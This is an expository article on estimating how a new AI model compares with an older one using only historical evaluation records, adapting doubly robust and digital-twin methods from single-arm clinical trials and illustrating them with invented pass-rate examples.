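# Comparing a new AI model with earlier models from historical evaluation records: doubly robust estimation without a concurrent control

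## Why a new model is often compared with old records

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of items, each a question, task or scenario on which the model gets a score. Developers and outside evaluators use the scores to judge what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Most often they want to know how models compare, such as whether a new model is more capable than the previous one, or at least as safe. The best evidence comes from giving both models the same items at the same time under the same test conditions, meaning everything about a run except the model and the item (tools, prompts, token budget, number of attempts, grader). Often nobody has done this, and the evaluator has new scores for the new model but only historical records for the older one, which are stored scores from items it attempted months earlier.

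Medical statisticians face the same problem in trials where every patient gets the new drug, leaving no untreated group for comparison. One solution is to use records of earlier patients to predict how each patient would have fared without the drug, then correct the average prediction using the prediction errors for those earlier patients. This is called doubly robust estimation because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either of its two statistical models is right. The same calculation works on test items, but whether the result is believable depends mostly on how the two sets of scores were produced.

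In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a new model 400 items and wants to know whether it beats an older model, whose only records are scores on 1,000 other items. If the new model's average is higher, it may be better, but its items may also be easier or the grader more lenient than before. The difference between the two averages combines all these effects.

OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its August models, that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI had moved to harder conversations drawn from production data after models scored close to the maximum on its earlier set, and the August card added a teen safety set that no earlier card contains. The card mainly compares the new models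 with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they were about to replace. This is the easy case because GPT-5.5 Instant was still in service.

### Obstacles to running the older model again

The most obvious obstacle to testing both models side by side is that the older one is no longer available. Most users can access a commercial model only through servers run by its developer or a partner. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how a model moves from active to legacy, then deprecated, and finally retired, when requests to it fail.

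METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, revised its test suite in January 2026. It had estimates for 33 models under the earlier version but produced new ones for only 14. Some of the missing models were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, the software through which a model calls its tools. Some had been so far behind the best models at release that METR expected them to make little difference to the trend. METR ran two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but it used its old software. The revision also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so METR's stored scores came partly from a different test.

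Even when the older model is still in service, money and time are obstacles to re-running it, especially in agent evaluations, where a model works through a task over many steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in all. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks in practice because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR does not manage to evaluate every new release, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. An organisation in that position is unlikely to spend weeks re-running older models.

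Evaluations are also expensive to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public leaderboard at about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times, to see how much scores vary between runs, would cost roughly $320,000. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. But cost is a much weaker reason to rely on old records for plain question sets. The same article describes work that cut MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and an evaluator can usually afford to run an old model on 100 questions. Agent benchmarks can be cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 before the ranking of models becomes less reliable.

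Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep records they have already paid for. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a running evaluation of AI agents in games that grew from 23 models to 39. For 15 of the original models, the evaluators kept 28,573 stored episodes, worth $367,200, or about $13 each. They had to run the other eight through an updated harness (the software that presents the items and records the results), which took 34,725 episodes.

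An evaluator who cannot run the older model on the new test often cannot run the new model on the old test either, because the old test's software has decayed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs public benchmarks, records an example in its change log for *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real software faults for models to repair. On 12 February 2026 it overhauled the scaffold, the environments in which the tasks run and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated only "key models", and its default graph leaves out every result from before the change. Epoch AI also explains that building a task environment involves downloading software from outside sources, so two copies built at different times from the same recipe may differ, and the build fails if a required version has disappeared. Even where the old test still runs, a new model may score close to the maximum on it,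 which was OpenAI's reason for changing its items.

### Trials, controls and digital twins

In a randomized medical trial, investigators randomly assign patients to a new drug or to standard care. The patients on standard care are the control group. They are a concurrent control because the investigators follow them over the same period as the patients on the new drug and measure them in the same way. Randomization makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything that affects the outcome, including things nobody measured, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the drug.

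Single-arm trials have no concurrent control group. In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons for running a single-arm trial: it needs fewer participants, finishes sooner, and helps a company decide early whether to continue with a drug, and a randomized trial is sometimes not feasible. The comparison group then has to come from outside the trial. A historical control is a group of patients who received standard care in the past and whose results are recorded in earlier trial data or medical records.

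Confounding makes historical controls risky. A confounder is a characteristic that differs between the two groups and also affects the outcome. If the earlier patients were sicker at the start, they would have done worse under any treatment, so the new drug looks better than it is. In a single-arm trial, the analyst has to identify the confounders, find them in both sets of data and adjust for them. Bias from any confounder that nobody recorded remains in the estimate.

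One way to adjust is to select past patients who resemble the present ones, or to give them more weight. Another is to use a digital twin. Suppose a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive nerve disease, joins a single-arm trial. A statistical model trained on historical patients uses this patient's characteristics at entry to predict how the disease would have progressed under standard care. That prediction is the twin, and the difference between it and the actual outcome is used to estimate the drug's effect. Bertolini and colleagues point out that simply averaging these differences can bias the estimate when the predictions come from machine learning, even if the model is sound, so they add the doubly robust correction.

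Some investigators use digital twins inside a randomized trial to make its estimate more precise. The best-known method, prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), uses each patient's predicted outcome to account for some of the variation between patients. The trial keeps a real control group, so a poor prediction mostly reduces precision, and randomization still guards against bias. When twins replace the control group, nobody in the trial receives standard care, and errors in the twins can carry directly into the estimated effect. *Causal inference and digital twins* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has issued a qualification opinion for PROCOVA, and describes fully synthetic control arms as still under regulatory evaluation.

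Comparing a new AI model with old records is like replacing a trial's control group, and the European opinion on PROCOVA offers little support for that. As some direct evidence for replacement, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite SyncTwin, a method that used British health records to re-create a large randomized trial of a cholesterol treatment and estimated a similar effect on LDL cholesterol. But this was a single reconstruction done after the trial, and they also warn that digital twins may perform worse when important variables are missing or when different sources record them inconsistently. Bertolini and colleagues are more enthusiastic, but they work for Unlearn.AI, a company that makes digital twins.

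### From patients to test items

The method carries over to AI evaluation if we think of the item as the patient, the model as the treatment, and the score as the outcome.

| Single-arm trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item |
| Baseline characteristics, such as age and severity of disease | Item features, such as subject, length and the time a person needs |
| New drug | New model |
| Standard care | Older model |
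| Past trials | Historical records |
| Digital twin | Outcome model, which predicts the older model's score on an item |

In the invented example, the 400 new items correspond to the patients in the single-arm trial, and the 1,000 old items correspond to the patients from the archive. The outcome model learns from the old items which kinds of item the older model tended to get right, then predicts what the older model would have scored on the new items.

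The analogy between a single-arm trial and an AI evaluation is imperfect in two ways, one of which favours the AI evaluator. A patient who has taken the drug cannot also go through the same months without it, and no one can call back the patients of a past trial. But an evaluator can give the same test item to both the new model and the older one, provided the older one is still available. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available afterwards. Even a small number of fresh runs of the older model would provide a kind of concurrent control that a single-arm trial cannot obtain for its own patients, so it makes sense to check whether such runs are possible before using historical records.

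Evaluation records are also harder to use than patient records in one respect, because test conditions tend to change for all items at once. An archive of patients usually covers many hospitals and years, and some of those patients will have received care much like today's. But if every old item went through the old harness and every new item through its replacement, we cannot use the items' features to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Test conditions can have a large effect. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the token budget from one million to ten million lifted performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. If a new model had a generous budget and an older one had a tight budget, part of the new model's lead would come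 from the budget.

This sometimes happens in medicine too, though it is closer to the norm in AI evaluations. Bertolini and colleagues discuss trials in which patients know they are getting the treatment, such as surgery, and may respond to that knowledge in a way that patients in the older data did not. Every patient in the trial is affected. Bertolini and colleagues suggest making an explicit assumption about the size of the placebo response and testing it against other studies where possible.

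### Neighbouring work in AI evaluation

No published study seems to have applied this exact estimator to successive AI models. The evidence for it comes from medicine and from related work in AI evaluation, most of which addresses a slightly different question.

Several methods reuse old results to reduce the number of runs a new model needs. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses item-by-item records of earlier models to choose which questions to put to a new one, so that a few queries give a narrow confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole question bank. The missing score there is the new model's, whereas in a comparison with old records it is the older model's. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) skips questions that an agent has almost always passed or almost always failed in recent runs and fills in the usual result, which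 is reasonable after a modest update but much less so after a change of model generation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores on whole benchmarks from those already known. Its completed scores preserve 92.1% of pairwise rankings, with a margin of five points. It also cautions that public scores mix different prompts, judges, harnesses and benchmark versions, so differences in test conditions are a problem here too.

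*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) is closer to this problem because it places a new model among historical ones before any person has compared them. But it uses AI judges to compare the new model's responses with those of the historical models, which provides a direct link between new and old models that records alone do not.

Researchers have already applied doubly robust estimation to AI evaluation. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it for evaluation by AI judges. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) estimates the value of different language models partly from logs of past use, and corrects these estimates with an experiment that assigns models at random. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes a mode for cases "when we cannot re-run the model" and a doubly robust mode that combines logs with new responses. It treats generating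 text as cheap and trustworthy grading as expensive, and it budgets for some trusted grades in each new setting to check whether the old calibration still holds. These last two methods use fresh or randomized data where a comparison with old records has to rely on an assumption.

The medical precedent is also more recent than the theory behind it. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) finds that analysts have rarely used doubly robust methods in single-arm trials with external controls, although the agencies that assess new treatments recommend them. Bertolini and colleagues add that most single-arm trials today either build no formal synthetic control or rely mainly on matching and weighting.

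## Stating exactly what is compared

Suppose that, in the invented example, someone labelled every item easy or hard before either model attempted it, and that the two sets contain very different proportions of each.

| Invented data | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model on the old set | 80% of 800 | 30% of 200 | 70% of 1,000 |
| New model on the new set | 90% of 100 | 50% of 300 | 60% of 400 |

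The new model's raw score is 60% and the older model's is 70%, but the new model leads by 10 points on easy items and by 20 on hard ones. Its total is lower only because three quarters of its items were hard, compared with a fifth of the older model's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

For a fairer comparison, we need the older model's score on the new mix. A quarter of the new items are easy and three quarters are hard, so with unchanged success rates the older model would have scored 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%. The new model is therefore 17.5 points better. The raw gap does not show this lead because the older model's score would have dropped 27.5 points, from 70% to 42.5%, on the harder set.

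The 42.5% describes 400 runs that nobody carried out, so we have to say what those runs would have been before we can judge whether the figure is right.

### Two scores for every item

For any item, let Y(1) be the new model's score and Y(0) the score the older model would get on the same item under today's test conditions. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. In the example, a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and the evaluator has only Y(1) for each of the 400 new items. Models often answer the same item differently on different runs, so the expected score, written E, averages over possible runs as well as items.

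The effect on the new items is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | new],

where the bar means "among". It is the new model's mean score on the new items minus what the older model would have scored on them. Medical statisticians know it as the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, because the average covers only the patients who received the drug. Wang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *A comparison of methods for estimating the average treatment effect*, a study led by statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe it as the usual effect of interest in a single-arm trial. Half of it is already on record, since the new model scored 60%. All the difficulty lies in E[Y(0) | new].

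The formula still leaves some choices open. An estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the estimation method or the resulting number. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) adapts international clinical trial guidelines for defining estimands to AI. Its framework covers the population of items, the handling of data, the metric, and the way of aggregating scores. In the invented example, the population is the new mix, the metric is pass or fail, and the aggregate is a plain mean, but data handling is still undecided. If a run crashes or hits its token limit, the evaluator can count it as a failure, repeat it or drop it. The evaluator needs to apply the same rule to both models, which may be impossible if the old records left out crashed runs.

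Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar argument about attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke bad behaviour that succeed. They argue that evaluators use these rates as evidence about underlying quantities, so those quantities have to be comparable. Their medical example compares a two-year survival rate for a new treatment with a three-year rate for the standard one, a mismatch that no sample size could fix. An evaluator would make the same mistake by attacking the older model once per item and the new model ten times. If each attack independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 65% of the time, so two equally safe models would seem 55 percentage points apart.

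### Which items to average over

We could also average over the old items to find how much better the new model would have done on the old test. In the example, this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. Both this figure and the 17.5 are correct, but they average over different sets of items. This one is lower because the new model's lead is larger on hard items and the old set has fewer of them.

Pooling all 1,400 items gives a third figure, 13.6 points. Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging External Controls in Clinical Trials*, object to this kind of average because it describes a mixture that depends on the two sample sizes, rather than either population. In this example, if the archive were ten times as large with the same mix of items, the pooled figure would fall to 12.2 without any change in either model.

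The choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose the new model had scored 70% on easy items instead of 90%, trailing by 10 points on those but still leading by 20 on hard ones. It would be 12.5 points ahead on the new mix and 4 points behind on the old one. This can happen with real models, and *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* includes a case in which one model does better on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

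The new items are usually the better target. Estimating the effect on them means predicting the older model's scores from 1,000 records, while estimating it on the old items would mean predicting the new model's scores from only 400. Evaluators also tend to replace a test because it no longer measures what they care about. But a deliberately difficult new set may differ greatly from everyday use. If 95% of real requests were easy, the new model's lead in everyday use would be 10.5 points. Fang and He (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Externally Controlled Trials and Beyond*, allow for this by letting the analyst specify the target population directly.

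The evaluator must also choose whether to compare the models on the 400 items themselves or on the wider range of items they represent. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a model's score on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and its score across all similar questions generalized accuracy. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough to judge whether a model did better on a particular release test, but a claim that it is better at hard problems in general requires generalized accuracy. In a comparison with historical records, the old items add sampling error to both measures, because the evaluator uses them to estimate the older model's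 success rates. The older model's 30% success rate on 200 hard items, for example, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Three conditions

Nobody has observed E[Y(0) | new], but we can calculate it from the old records if three conditions hold: consistency, overlap and comparability. X stands for an item's measured features. In the example, the only feature is the label easy or hard.

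Consistency means that a recorded score is the potential outcome it stands for. Bertolini and colleagues explain that the treatment must have only one version and that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. In AI evaluation, "the older model" must refer to one fixed version, although a product name can cover several. Each item must also start from a clean state, because if an agent carries notes from one item to the next, its scores depend on the order of the items.

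Consistency can also hide an assumption about test conditions. An old record shows the older model's score under the conditions at the time, while Y(0) refers to its score under today's conditions. To distinguish them, Liu and colleagues label each potential outcome with the data source as well as the treatment. They show that comparing treated outcomes under current conditions with control outcomes under the old conditions gives the desired effect plus a second term. For AI models, that term is the average amount by which today's test conditions would have changed the older model's scores on the new items. Using a single Y(0) for both scores assumes that this term is zero.

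Fang and He target the mixed comparison because it is often the one of practical interest, but Liu and colleagues say it is not a valid causal quantity unless the two versions of the outcome agree. Both positions make sense for AI. A company replacing a whole system, including its tools and prompts, may reasonably want to compare the new system with the old one, provided the same grader scores both. Anyone who wants to know whether the model itself improved has to hold the tools and prompts fixed as well as the grader.

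Overlap means that every kind of item in the new evaluation also occurs in the historical records. Formally, P(old | X = x) must be above zero for every x found among the new items. If 40 new items needed a web browser and no old item did, the records would contain no direct evidence of how the older model would have done on those 40. The records can also include kinds of items that the new evaluation lacks. For example, if they held 500 translation items and the new evaluation had none, the analysis could ignore those items.

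Comparability means that old and new items with the same measured features would get the same expected score from the older model:

E[Y(0) | new, X] = E[Y(0) | old, X].

In the example, the older model must be as likely to pass a new hard item as an old hard item. The evaluator cannot check this from the records because they contain no older-model scores on new items. The evaluator has to argue for it from how people wrote and chose the two sets. A rough difficulty label is weak support. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. If the labels in the example were equally poor, the new "hard" items might be much harder than the old ones. The 42.5% would then be too high, and the new model's lead would be larger than 17.5 points.

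Given the three conditions, the calculation takes three steps. Two textbooks, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), give essentially the same proof.

1. E[Y(0) | new] = E[ E[Y(0) | new, X] | new ]. We can average within each kind of item first, then across kinds in the proportions of the new set.
2. This equals E[ E[Y(0) | old, X] | new ]. By comparability, the older model's expected score on each kind of item is the same in the old set.
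3. This equals E[ E[Y | old, X] | new ], where Y is the recorded score. By consistency, the records show Y(0) for the old items.

Overlap ensures that the inner average exists for every kind of new item. In the example, the inner averages are 80% and 30%. Weighting them by the new set's proportions, 25% and 75%, gives 42.5% again.

### Why equal averages are enough

Statisticians often state a stronger form of comparability than the proof requires. Bertolini and colleagues write it as (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | X, where A marks membership of the new group and ⊥ means "is independent of". For test items, this would mean that items with the same features have the same joint distribution of scores from the two models, whether they are in the new set or the old one. The proof requires only that the older model's average score on such items be the same in both sets.

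The evaluator doesn't need to estimate Y(1) because the new model's actual scores on the new items are known. Farrell (2013), in *Robust Inference on Average Treatment Effects with Possibly More Covariates than Observations*, explains that the comparison group has to stand in for the treated group, "but not the other way around."

If the new model's developer had trained it on problems very like the new items, it would do better on hard new items than on hard old ones. This would violate the joint condition, but we could still estimate the effect on the new items, though that effect might be a poor guide to the model's general ability. If the older model had instead trained on the old items, its records would overstate how well it would do on new ones, and the estimate would be wrong. Because of this asymmetry, an evaluator estimating the effect on the new items should be especially concerned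 about leaks of the old items to the older model.

Independence also restricts the whole distribution of scores, but the proof requires only equal means, an observation Farrell credits to Heckman, Ichimura and Todd (1997). Assuming only equal means makes no difference for pass/fail scores, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution. It can help with partial credit. For example, the older model might earn 30 points out of 100 on every old hard item, but 100 points on 30% of the new hard items and zero on the rest. The means are equal, so the estimated difference in means is still correct.

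The drawback, as Farrell notes, is that equal means do not guarantee a valid comparison once we transform the scores. In the partial-credit case, the older model would score above 50 on none of the old hard items but on 30% of the new ones. To compare the share of items above 50, an evaluator has to assume comparability for that share.

### Items, people or whole models

So far the unit, the thing that has a Y(1) and a Y(0), has been an item. Running an item repeatedly measures its score more precisely but does not add units. Ten slight variations on one task also give much less information than ten unrelated tasks.

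Other studies, especially studies of uplift (how much AI helps someone do a task), use people or their work as units. Y(1) is then the result with AI and Y(0) the result without it. The control group can be hard to maintain as people come to depend on the tools. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment with 57 experienced open-source developers that began in August 2025. The developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. But some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

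In METR's earlier study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new one, developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit and calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

Holding tasks back mainly changed which effect was being estimated, from the effect of AI on all of a developer's tasks to its effect on those the developer was willing to risk doing without AI. The two groups of submitted tasks were still alike on average because they were assigned at random. Unfinished tasks threaten the comparison more directly. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned that way, so the finished tasks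 in the two groups may no longer be alike.

METR is considering assigning whole developers to one condition for all their tasks. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the study would have less power to detect an effect. METR could also use the no-AI times from the first study as a historical control. But only 10 of the 57 developers took part in both studies, and the new recruits came from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. It would be hard to argue that the two groups are comparable without detailed records of the developers and their tasks.

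The effect on the new items compares two particular models. An evaluator could instead treat whole models as units, for instance to study whether a new training method makes models safer. There would then be only one new unit, however many items it attempted. The 400 items would help show how that model behaves, but not how much another model trained in the same way would differ from it. The evaluator would have to compare one model with a trend across earlier ones, which requires other methods.

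### Failure rates and adaptive audits

In a safety test, the score often records a failure, such as complying with a dangerous request, so lower is better. An evaluator can report the change from the older model to the new one as a difference in failure rates or as their ratio. Both use the same estimate of how the older model would have done on the new items, but they can give very different impressions. A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% both halve the failure rate, but over a million similar requests the first prevents 10,000 failures and the second prevents 100. The difference is therefore more useful for judging total harm.

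The ratio sometimes carries over better than the difference from one mix of items to another. In a separate invented case, the older model fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of adversarial ones, and the new model halves both rates. If 80% of requests are ordinary, the overall rate falls from 2.8% to 1.4%. If only 25% are ordinary, it falls from about 7.8% to 3.9%. The difference almost triples while the ratio stays at one half. The ratio stays the same only because the new model improved in the same proportion on both kinds of request. Ratios are also unstable when failures are rare. Predicting two older-model failures instead of four on 400 new items doubles the ratio but changes the difference by half a percentage point. It makes sense to report both the ratio and the difference, along with the older model's predicted failure rate.

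Some safety tests also complicate the choice of features, because an auditor (a person or another AI model) chooses each message based on the tested model's last reply. The length of the conversation and the pressure the auditor applies then depend partly on the model's behaviour. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017), a report on a competition between statistical methods, states the usual requirement that analysts adjust only for variables measured before the treatment or unaffected by it.

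A hypothetical audit gives two models the same 100 scenarios. The auditor applies extra pressure whenever a model hesitates, and the models fail only under that pressure. The older model hesitates in 40 scenarios and fails in 20 of them. The new model hesitates in only the 10 most difficult scenarios and fails in 8 of them. Its overall failure rate is 8%, which is 12 percentage points lower than the older model's 20%.

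Suppose an analyst treats "the auditor applied more pressure" as a feature of the item. The older model failed in half of its high-pressure conversations, and 10% of the new model's conversations were high-pressure, so the analyst predicts a failure rate of 5% for the older model. The new model's failure rate of 8% then looks 3 points worse. The adjustment has removed the new model's main improvement, hesitating less often, from the comparison.

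The analyst should use only features fixed before the first message, such as the scenario's topic, its opening instruction and the maximum number of turns. The auditor's rules for applying pressure are part of the test conditions and must be the same for both models, even though the resulting conversations will differ.

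## Predicting what the older model would have scored

The table of pass rates for easy and hard items is already a simple outcome model. It predicts that the older model has a 30% chance of passing a new item labelled hard. But a single label captures little about an item, and adding more features quickly leaves too few old items of each kind. Five features with three levels each make 243 kinds of item, so the 1,000 old items in the invented example would average about four per kind. Evaluators therefore need a statistical model that can also use results from similar items.

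The inputs can include an item's subject, length and difficulty rating, the time a person needs for it and the tools it requires. Whoever records these features should do so in the same way for both sets, without knowing how any model scored. The output for each new item is an expected score, which for a pass/fail item is the probability of a pass. Rounding these probabilities to a pass or a fail would distort the average. In the example, every easy item would count as a pass and every hard one as a fail, so the older model's predicted score on the new items would drop from 42.5% to 25%.

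### Regression on item features

For pass/fail scores, the standard method is logistic regression:

μ(x) = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here μ(x) is the older model's chance of passing an item with features x, and σ turns any number into a probability. The analyst chooses the coefficients b that make the older model's recorded scores most probable. If the only feature is x₁, which is 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones, the invented data give b₀ = 1.39 and b₁ = −2.23. The predictions are then σ(1.39) = 80% for easy items and σ(1.39 − 2.23) = 30% for hard ones, as in the table. Each further feature adds a term to the sum inside σ. A more flexible method, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), can capture curved relationships and interactions between features that this sum misses, but it usually needs more data.

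Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands an item can make, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of social science, and had a language model rate every item on each. They added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, then fitted a separate random forest for each of 15 language models to predict from these 19 numbers whether that model would answer an item correctly.

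Zhou and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the predictions ranked items. AUROC is the chance that an item the model passed had a higher prediction than one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on unseen items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks withheld from training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks withheld from training. Calibration matters more than ranking when comparing averages. If predictions are well calibrated, the model passes about 40% of the items with a predicted pass rate of 40%. The average calibration error rose from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. An error of four percentage points would matter little to a 17.5-point lead, but it could create or hide a three-point lead. They attribute much of the decline to training data that did not cover every combination of demands, which is a lack of overlap.

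### Ability minus difficulty

The regression above uses only the older model's scores. Evaluators often have other models' scores on the old items too, and these can show that an item is hard even when its features suggest otherwise. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, makes use of them. In its simplest form,

P(model i passes item j) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and βⱼ the item's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on an item one unit easier. Analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of models and items.

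A new item has no β until some model has attempted it. Exam boards have the same problem with new questions. They usually include the questions unscored in a live exam and analyse the answers, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. An AI evaluator could similarly run the new items on other models that have also attempted old items, which would put both sets of difficulties on one scale. The alternative is to predict difficulty from the item itself. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a study of Brazil's national school exam, concludes from earlier research that a question's text gives meaningful but incomplete information about its difficulty.

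Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted difficulty for coding tasks in two steps. They first estimated difficulties from existing results, then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict them from task features f:

β̂ = w·f + b, so that P(pass) = σ(θ − β̂).

For any one older model, this has the same form as logistic regression, except that the coefficients come from many models' results. Ge and colleagues also cite a finding that difficulty on this scale is linear in the logarithm of human completion time, so that time is an obvious feature to include. The problem statement alone was often not enough to predict difficulty well. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the reference solution to a numerical encoding of the text raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.824, so an evaluator who has kept solutions and test files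 for the old items should use them.

We can't estimate the new items' difficulty from the new model's scores alone, because one model's scores determine only the gap between its ability and the items' difficulty. Suppose for simplicity that all 400 new items in the invented example are equally difficult. The new model's 60% then implies a gap of 0.41, but the lead we calculate depends on the difference in ability we assume between the two models. If we assume that both have the same ability, the older one would also have scored 60%, and the new model has no lead. If we assume that the new model is one unit more able, the older one would have scored about 36%, and the lead is 24 points.

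If the new model has also attempted some old items, the evaluator can estimate its ability from those and use that estimate to work out how difficult the new items are. This assumes that the new model's lead over the older model, measured in units of ability, is the same on both sets of items. The assumption would be wrong if the developer had trained the new model on problems resembling the new items, because those items would then look easier than they were for the older model. Anyone who estimates difficulty this way should state the assumption alongside the result.

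### Completing a table of scores

Low-rank completion starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark or item, and fills the gaps using patterns in the known scores. BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, first applies a logit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and standardises each column. It then predicts each missing entry as

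x̂ₘᵦ = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + uₘ₁vᵦ₁ + uₘ₂vᵦ₂.

The offsets serve much the same purpose as ability and difficulty. The two products, which use two numbers u for each model and two numbers v for each benchmark, allow models to have different strengths. "Rank 2" refers to these two products.

The table covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of its cells filled. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested it on 27 newly released models, using only older models' results and a few scores from each new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures counted the known scores as having zero error, so part of the drop in error came simply from having more known scores.

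A new benchmark is an empty column in the table, so there are no scores from which to estimate its offset or v. Every benchmark in the BenchPress study had scores from at least eight models, and predictions became significantly worse when the researchers removed three quarters of a benchmark's training scores. If only the new model has attempted the new test, completing the table again requires separating the model's ability from the items' difficulty.

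### A known model on new items

In its test on new releases, BenchPress predicts a new model's scores on known benchmarks, as do other methods for reducing the number of runs a new model needs. A comparison with historical records instead requires predicting a known older model's scores on new items. Low error on the first task does not imply low error on the second.

Ge and colleagues tested predictions for new agents on tasks that other agents had already attempted, and for known agents on new tasks. Each new agent was a new pairing of a language model and a scaffold that had appeared separately in the training data. For these agents, AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. For known agents on new tasks from the same two benchmarks, it was 0.84 and 0.79. When they withheld two other benchmarks completely, AUROC for known agents was between 0.67 and 0.74, depending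 on the benchmark and features. It would have been about 0.91 if the tasks' difficulties had been known.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) also studied known models on new benchmarks, but gave the predictor far less information. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and described each test and its set-up without naming the dataset or giving any results. GPT-5 then predicted each score from the description. Its mean error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 for those from 2025, compared with 21.4 and 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. On 79 results collected as soon as the papers appeared, the error was 15.0 points.

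An error of 15 points is almost as large as the new model's lead in the invented example, so a description is a poor substitute for item-level records. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, so a language model may be more useful for rating items than for predicting the final score. A language model's predictions may also draw on published results in its training data. In the BenchPress study, GPT-5.5 predicted scores with a median error of 3.50 points when given the names of models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points without them. An evaluator testing such a predictor should hide the names or use results published after the predictor's training ended.

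### The plug-in estimate

Once we have a fitted outcome model μ̂, the simplest estimate of the effect on the new items is the plug-in estimate:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the n new items and Yᵢ is the new model's score. In the invented example, this gives the 17.5-point lead found earlier.

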